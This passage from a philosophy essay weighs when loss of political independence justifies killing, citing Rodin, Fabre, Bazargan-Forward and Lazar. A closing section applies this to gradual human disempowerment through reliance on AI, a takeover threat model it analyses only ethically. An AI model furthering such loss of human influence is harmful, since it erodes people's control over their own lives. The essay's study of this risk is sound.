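In a 2002 book, the philosopher David Rodin applied this reasoning to war. He imagined a foreign army that wants territory or political control and will use violence only against people who resist. As *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* explains, Rodin held that people may kill only to defend central rights, such as the rights not to be killed, maimed or enslaved. He did not count political independence among these rights, so he concluded that lethal resistance to this bloodless invasion would be disproportionate.

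In a later essay, *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, Rodin includes torture, rape and lasting displacement from one's home among the threats that can justify killing. By this standard, the captive could justifiably kill to avoid her fate, but the ward could not. The subject's case is less clear. She has food and a decent home, but if her rulers decide where she lives and what work she does, her condition is close to slavery.

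Rodin supports his view of political independence with the example of Cadbury, a British chocolate maker that the American company Kraft took over in 2010. Cadbury had been an independent community with its own values and traditions for nearly two centuries, but nobody thought its staff were entitled to defend it with guns. Rodin thinks they wouldn't have been entitled to even if Kraft had broken the law. But unlike the ward, who can't resign from her society, Cadbury's employees could resign from the company, and they remained citizens with a vote.

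Rodin also denies that an invader's threats make resistance easier to justify. Locke thought a person may kill a robber who threatens her life to get her money. Rodin replies that if resisting will lead an aggressor to kill innocent people, their deaths count against resisting, though somewhat less than they would if no wrongdoer had intervened.

Rodin illustrates this with an armed villain who occupies a family's house, eats their food and makes them do all the work, with no foreseeable end. The family could drive him out, but one of the children would probably die. Rodin suspects that most people think the family should not resist.

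This example is better evidence about claims than the Model Penal Code, because the person who would die is innocent. It suggests that a child's claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim not to live in servitude, even when his death would spare several people from it. But parents owe their child special care, and the villain might leave or die. If he could hold the family in servitude for life, more people might think they should take the risk.

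Like Rodin, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe think that killing in war has to satisfy the same moral principles as killing elsewhere. Anyone who accepts this has to ask whether an individual's political interests are ever important enough to kill for. Fabre thinks a minimally decent life includes some control over one's social and political environment, and that people may kill to protect what such a life requires. But she denies that sovereignty rights alone are important enough to justify killing.

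Fabre instead defends resistance in stages. Citizens may block the invaders without lethal force, and if the invaders start shooting, the citizens may shoot back in self-defense. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* objects that they could still surrender. Besides, if a landowner shoves a trespasser who then lunges at him with a knife, the landowner may kill in self-defense, but that doesn't show that he may kill to protect his land. The article proposes that nations may fight for collective goods such as self-determination. Even if they may, the value of such goods isn't part of any one person's claim.

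Bazargan-Forward comes closer to justifying lethal defence by what an individual loses. He points out that each invader helps to violate the political rights of millions, and these violations together might make the invader liable to be killed, but this again depends on numbers. His main argument is that people may kill to protect their self-respect, since many invaders would impose norms that make it hard for people to see their own way of life as worthwhile. If he is right, the subject could often kill to avoid subjugation. The ward could do so only if losing her say in society also undermined her self-respect, and Bazargan-Forward accepts that an invasion could take away political rights without undermining self-respect.

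Most of these writers agree about slavery. The philosopher Seth Lazar observes that it is clear why people may use military force to stop mass enslavement or mass killing, but surprisingly hard to justify national defence in general. The writers disagree mostly about people like the ward, and about how closely the subjects of a conquered country would resemble slaves.

### Losing power when nobody takes it

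In the scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people slowly lose their influence, without any invasion, as companies, governments and customers each rely more on AI for their own reasons. A woman could become a ward or even a subject without anyone setting out to subjugate her.

Whether a person's loss results from wrongdoing should make little difference to her claim on a rescuer. McMahan asks what someone should do if she could prevent either a terrorist bombing that would kill fifty people or an accidental gas explosion that would kill fifty others and slightly injure a few more. He thinks it reasonable to prevent the gas explosion. If a few minor injuries can decide the matter, preventing wrongdoing for its own sake cannot count for much. If one woman would lose 240 units in a coup and another would lose 250 through economic change, an agent who could help only one of them should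 probably help the second.

The lack of a wrongdoer matters more to what the woman herself may do. She may kill a kidnapper if she has to, but she may not kill an engineer or a customer whose contribution to her loss was tiny and innocent. She might also have lost less than the victim of a coup, if being under someone's power is bad in itself and nobody has power over her.

A loss that no one inflicted can still involve wrongdoing. McMahan thinks that wantonly letting Old die, when one could easily save him, is as wrong as wantonly letting Young die. Likewise, people who could easily stop a gradual loss of power, and who know what it would do to others, may wrong those others by letting it happen. If someone gains the power to restore the woman's freedom and refuses, he wrongs her from then on, even though he never took her freedom away.

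Death can come from an illness that is nobody's fault, but slavery is always something one person does to another, and that is part of why it horrifies people. Someone who judges a gradual loss of power by that horror may therefore overestimate the victim's claim to be rescued, which depends mainly on what her remaining years would be like.
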